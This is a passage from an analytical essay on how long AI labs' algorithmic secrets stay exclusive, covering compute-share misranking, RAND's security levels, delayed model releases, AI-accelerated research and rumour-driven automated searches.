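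Because figures on chips are much easier to get than figures on methods, outsiders often judge labs by their share of compute. Suppose lab A has 60,000 chips and lab B has 40,000. If B's methods are 1.5 times as efficient as A's, the two labs are level. If B's methods are 2.2 times as efficient, B has the equivalent of 88,000 chips and is ahead. Ranking the labs by compute share gives the wrong order whenever the smaller lab's hidden lead in efficiency exceeds the ratio of the larger lab's chips to its own.

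Outsiders are therefore most likely to misrank labs with similar numbers of chips. A tenfold difference in chips is much harder to overcome. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the smaller lab's secrets would need a half-life of 17 months to close the gap if all its gains were exclusive, or almost six years if only a quarter were. Epoch AI similarly concluded that better methods help Chinese and open-weight developers but probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute.

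A single model's training compute can mislead in the same way. According to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would put the better model second. Epoch AI also thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size.

### How much the labs are hiding

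In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that secrets matter more than chips. He expected American labs to be years ahead of China by default, and wrote that if they protected their secrets, the lead could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold. But he thought the labs' security was so poor that they would give the lead away.

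His figures hold only if secrets last a long time or progress is fast. He assumed a baseline gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, even if every gain is exclusive, a tenfold lead requires secrets with a half-life of 17 months, and a hundredfold lead requires almost three years. The first half-life is near the upper end of what the known cases allow, and the second is beyond it. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. If these raise the yearly gain to tenfold, the half-lives fall to about 8 and 17 months, and both become plausible.

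Aschenbrenner warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and named reinforcement learning as one of the areas where labs were looking for them. Reinforcement learning did produce a breakthrough in reasoning models, and DeepSeek published a recipe for training them in January 2025, well within his period. But there is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the recipe, and OpenAI's o1 had already shown that the approach worked, so better security at OpenAI might not have made any difference.

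He thinks labs can defend their secrets because trading firms defend theirs. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation would be enough to give away a firm's whole advantage, yet the firms keep it. He also estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a particular breakthrough. The comparison is a good one for leaks, but unlike a trading firm, a lab usually sells the public access to a model that shows its new method works.

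Shlegeris doubts that labs now have "that much secret sauce" because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In the formula, his view corresponds to a small exclusive share, which keeps the lead below about 2 for most half-lives. But he expects that to change if one company's AI systems begin to speed up its own research. That company could release less, and he thinks gossip might stop too.

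So the two men disagree less than it seems. Aschenbrenner conceded that everything had been published until a couple of years earlier, and he was forecasting what would happen once the labs stopped publishing. Shlegeris was describing the situation in May 2026. By then, the divergence Aschenbrenner predicted between open and closed models had not appeared, at least in models that people could test.

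The RAND team takes no side, giving a range from weeks to years. But if some secrets last weeks and others last years, an average half-life hides how much of the lead comes from the few that last. Suppose nine-tenths of a lab's gains last one month and one-tenth last three years. The typical secret is gone in a month, and anyone who follows the gossip would conclude that the lab can't keep anything secret. The average life is still 4.5 months, the lead is a factor of 1.5, and the few long-lived secrets supply four-fifths of it. Shlegeris could therefore be right about almost every secret he hears of and still underestimate the lead, because he is least likely to hear of the ones that last.

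### What security can and cannot lengthen

Security inside a lab can stop an employee from copying a document, keep a visitor from reading a screen, or reduce the number of people who know a method, but it doesn't prevent a rival from working out the same method from published papers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each lab to judge, among other things, how likely someone else is to discover an insight independently.

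The framework has five cumulative levels, each designed to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. Each level also includes the measures RAND recommends for protecting model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions | Very small |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers | Very small |
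| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Research networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Changes how the organisation operates |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and $1 billion | Government-style vetting, all work at approved sites, living quarters on site | Severe |

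The scheme uses compartments from level 2 upwards. At level 2, teams share information only with people who need it. At level 3, each compartment has a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. Level 4 separates the compartments with encryption, so a planted employee gets only one part of the lab's knowledge. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

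That last rule is hard for AI labs to follow because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. GCHQ's clearance rules caused a similar problem when it was looking for a practical form of public-key encryption. Level 5 facilities can also take years to build, and the RAND team thinks labs would probably need government help to reach the upper two levels.

Labs seem to be some way from those levels. Delaney and Acharya (*The Hidden AI Frontier*, AI Frontiers, 2025) write that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2 of RAND's scheme for securing model weights, though it is impossible to tell exactly where each company stands. They also report that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. They consider level 5 too expensive for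 any single company, and expect companies to invest too little in security because competitors can move faster without it.

Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth slowing research for. If it slowed American research by 10%, he reasons, the country would keep an advantage growing at 90% of full speed, which is better than having everything stolen at once. The formula supports a milder version of this argument that doesn't assume instant theft. Slowing research by 10% cuts the exponent by 10%, and preventing a share p of all losses divides it by 1 − p, so the lead grows if p is more than 10%. In general, security increases the lead when the percentage of losses it prevents is larger than the percentage by which it slows research.

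Whether security can meet that condition depends on how secrets are lost. In an invented case with monthly hazards of 6% for rediscovery, 4% for leaks and 1% for theft, perfect security would prevent 5 of every 11 losses and double the lead from 2.3 to 4.6. The lab would be slightly better off even if that security slowed research by 40%. If rediscovery caused 95% of losses, perfect security that slowed research by 10% would shrink the lead. Nobody has good figures for the real proportions.

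The lab that pays for security may not get most of the benefit. If security slows a lab down, it loses ground to its American competitors, while all of them gain if China learns less. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons and thinks it explains why labs do too little about security on their own.

### Keeping the model inside

Security can at least delay the hint that prompts rivals to start searching. The strongest hint is usually a product, so a lab can often keep a secret longer by delaying a model's release than by guarding the method. In an earlier invented example, a secret had a hazard of 2% a month until the lab launched a product and 30% a month afterwards. The table shows the average life of such a secret, and the lead at a threefold yearly gain, for three launch dates.

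| Launch | Average life of the secret | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 6.9 months | 1.9 |
| Month 10 | 11.8 months | 2.9 |
| Month 16 | 16.1 months | 4.4 |

If the launch stays in month 10, halving the hazard before it would raise the lead only from 2.9 to 3.1. Delaying the launch by six months would raise the lead much more.

Labs already hold models back to some extent. Delaney and Acharya write that every major model spends months in internal testing and refinement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. OpenAI kept o1 internal for about ten months after the first press report about Q*.

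They expect the practice to grow because a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers may be worth more to a lab if it is kept in-house than if it is sold, since selling it would also help competitors. Google had already trained a coding assistant for its own engineers on the company's internal data.

But a company that doesn't release its best model gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival that does. Shlegeris thinks competition has shortened these delays and that OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months again, as it did with GPT-4. Anthropic had no plans in May 2026 to release its Mythos model, but it published test results a month after it began using the model internally, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do. Only a lab that is confident it is well ahead can delay a release without much risk, so a lab that already has a lead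 can more easily hide more of it.

Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a lead. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. With moderate noise, the scale detected the doubling within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed. The scale also covers only models that have been run on the tests.

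### When AI does the research

AI systems that speed up research would increase a lab's lead even if its secrets lasted no longer. If the lab's methods improve twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold. With a six-month half-life for secrets, the lead then rises from a factor of 2.2 to 9^0.72, or 4.9.

This assumes that only one lab speeds up. If its rivals' AI systems also search twice as fast and find its methods in half the time, the half-life falls to three months and the lead returns to 2.2. Leaks and theft may not speed up as much, since they depend partly on people talking or changing jobs. In the invented case with hazards of 6%, 4% and 1%, doubling everyone's research speed doubles only the 6% hazard of rediscovery, and the lead rises from 2.3 to 2.9. General access to AI researchers would therefore increase hidden leads a little. For a large increase, one lab would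 need much better AI researchers than its rivals, or many more of them.

Labs with more compute are better placed to get this advantage because, as Epoch AI notes, they can run more copies of the best models on their own research. In April 2026, Epoch described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to become much larger within a few years. A lab that keeps its best model to itself would also have a research tool that its rivals cannot use.

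The available measurements do not show how much AI speeds up research. According to Epoch AI's list, its researchers found that the developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code (finished changes that would normally take a great deal of work) on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI by 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya. These figures do not mean that research became four times, or even 25%, faster, because researchers also have to choose problems and wait for experiments to run.

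METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, finds it credible that AI has begun to accelerate algorithmic progress, but hard to tell by how much. Few good tests measure how well AI systems improve training methods. Most of them have no human score for comparison, or only the score a person reached after 8 or 40 hours, and their tasks often differ from the work at frontier labs.

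More AI researchers may also not produce proportionally more progress. Phil Trammell of Epoch argues in a July 2026 report that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide a problem, coordinate and combine the results. Compute may be another limit. If most large gains come from methods that help only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, thousands of AI researchers would still have to wait for the few large runs their lab has the compute to do.

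Using AI for research could also reduce leaks, because a lab could tell fewer people about each method, and AI systems don't socialize with people at other labs or leave to join a competitor. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase can reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another. At level 4 they rule out assistants that run on anyone else's systems. A frontier lab can run its own model on its own machines, but a company that rents its AI from a competitor would have to choose between security and speed.

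### Rumours and mass searches

In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote of his field that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project reaches its full potential (quoted in Willison, 2026).

One of his cases is a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, by a young mathematician named Stadlmann. Within days of its publication, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*. Because her proof was public, the companies were building on it rather than rediscovering it.

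A second dispute, over credit, is closer to the loss of a secret. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, announced three proofs with a preliminary finding on a major unsolved problem. Buckmaster's statement, which gives only one side of the dispute, alleged that a parallel effort at OpenAI had built on their work before it was public.

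If AI labs could search for one another's methods in this way, a rumour would do as much damage as a product launch. Suppose that, in the invented example with a launch in month 10, a newspaper reports the project's existence in month 4 and rivals immediately begin an automated search. The hazard then jumps six months earlier, and the lead falls from 2.9 to 1.9. The reports about Q* had no such visible effect, but a similar report today might give rivals a much better chance of working out the method, because they could try dozens of explanations at once.

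The comparison with mathematics holds better for ideas that a rival can test quickly and with little compute. A program can quickly verify a formal proof, and a lab can test a new reward for reinforcement learning on a small model. Methods that help only in very large runs are harder to find with such tests. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the 2020 and 2022 rules for dividing compute between model size and data perform about equally well at the scale of the 2020 experiments and differ only in larger runs. An automated search that used only small models could have tried the better rule without detecting its advantage.

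Tao also worries that researchers will respond by no longer sharing promising directions. Frontier labs had already moved that way for commercial reasons. If university researchers did the same, rivals would have fewer public ideas to help them work out a lab's methods, and some secrets would last longer.
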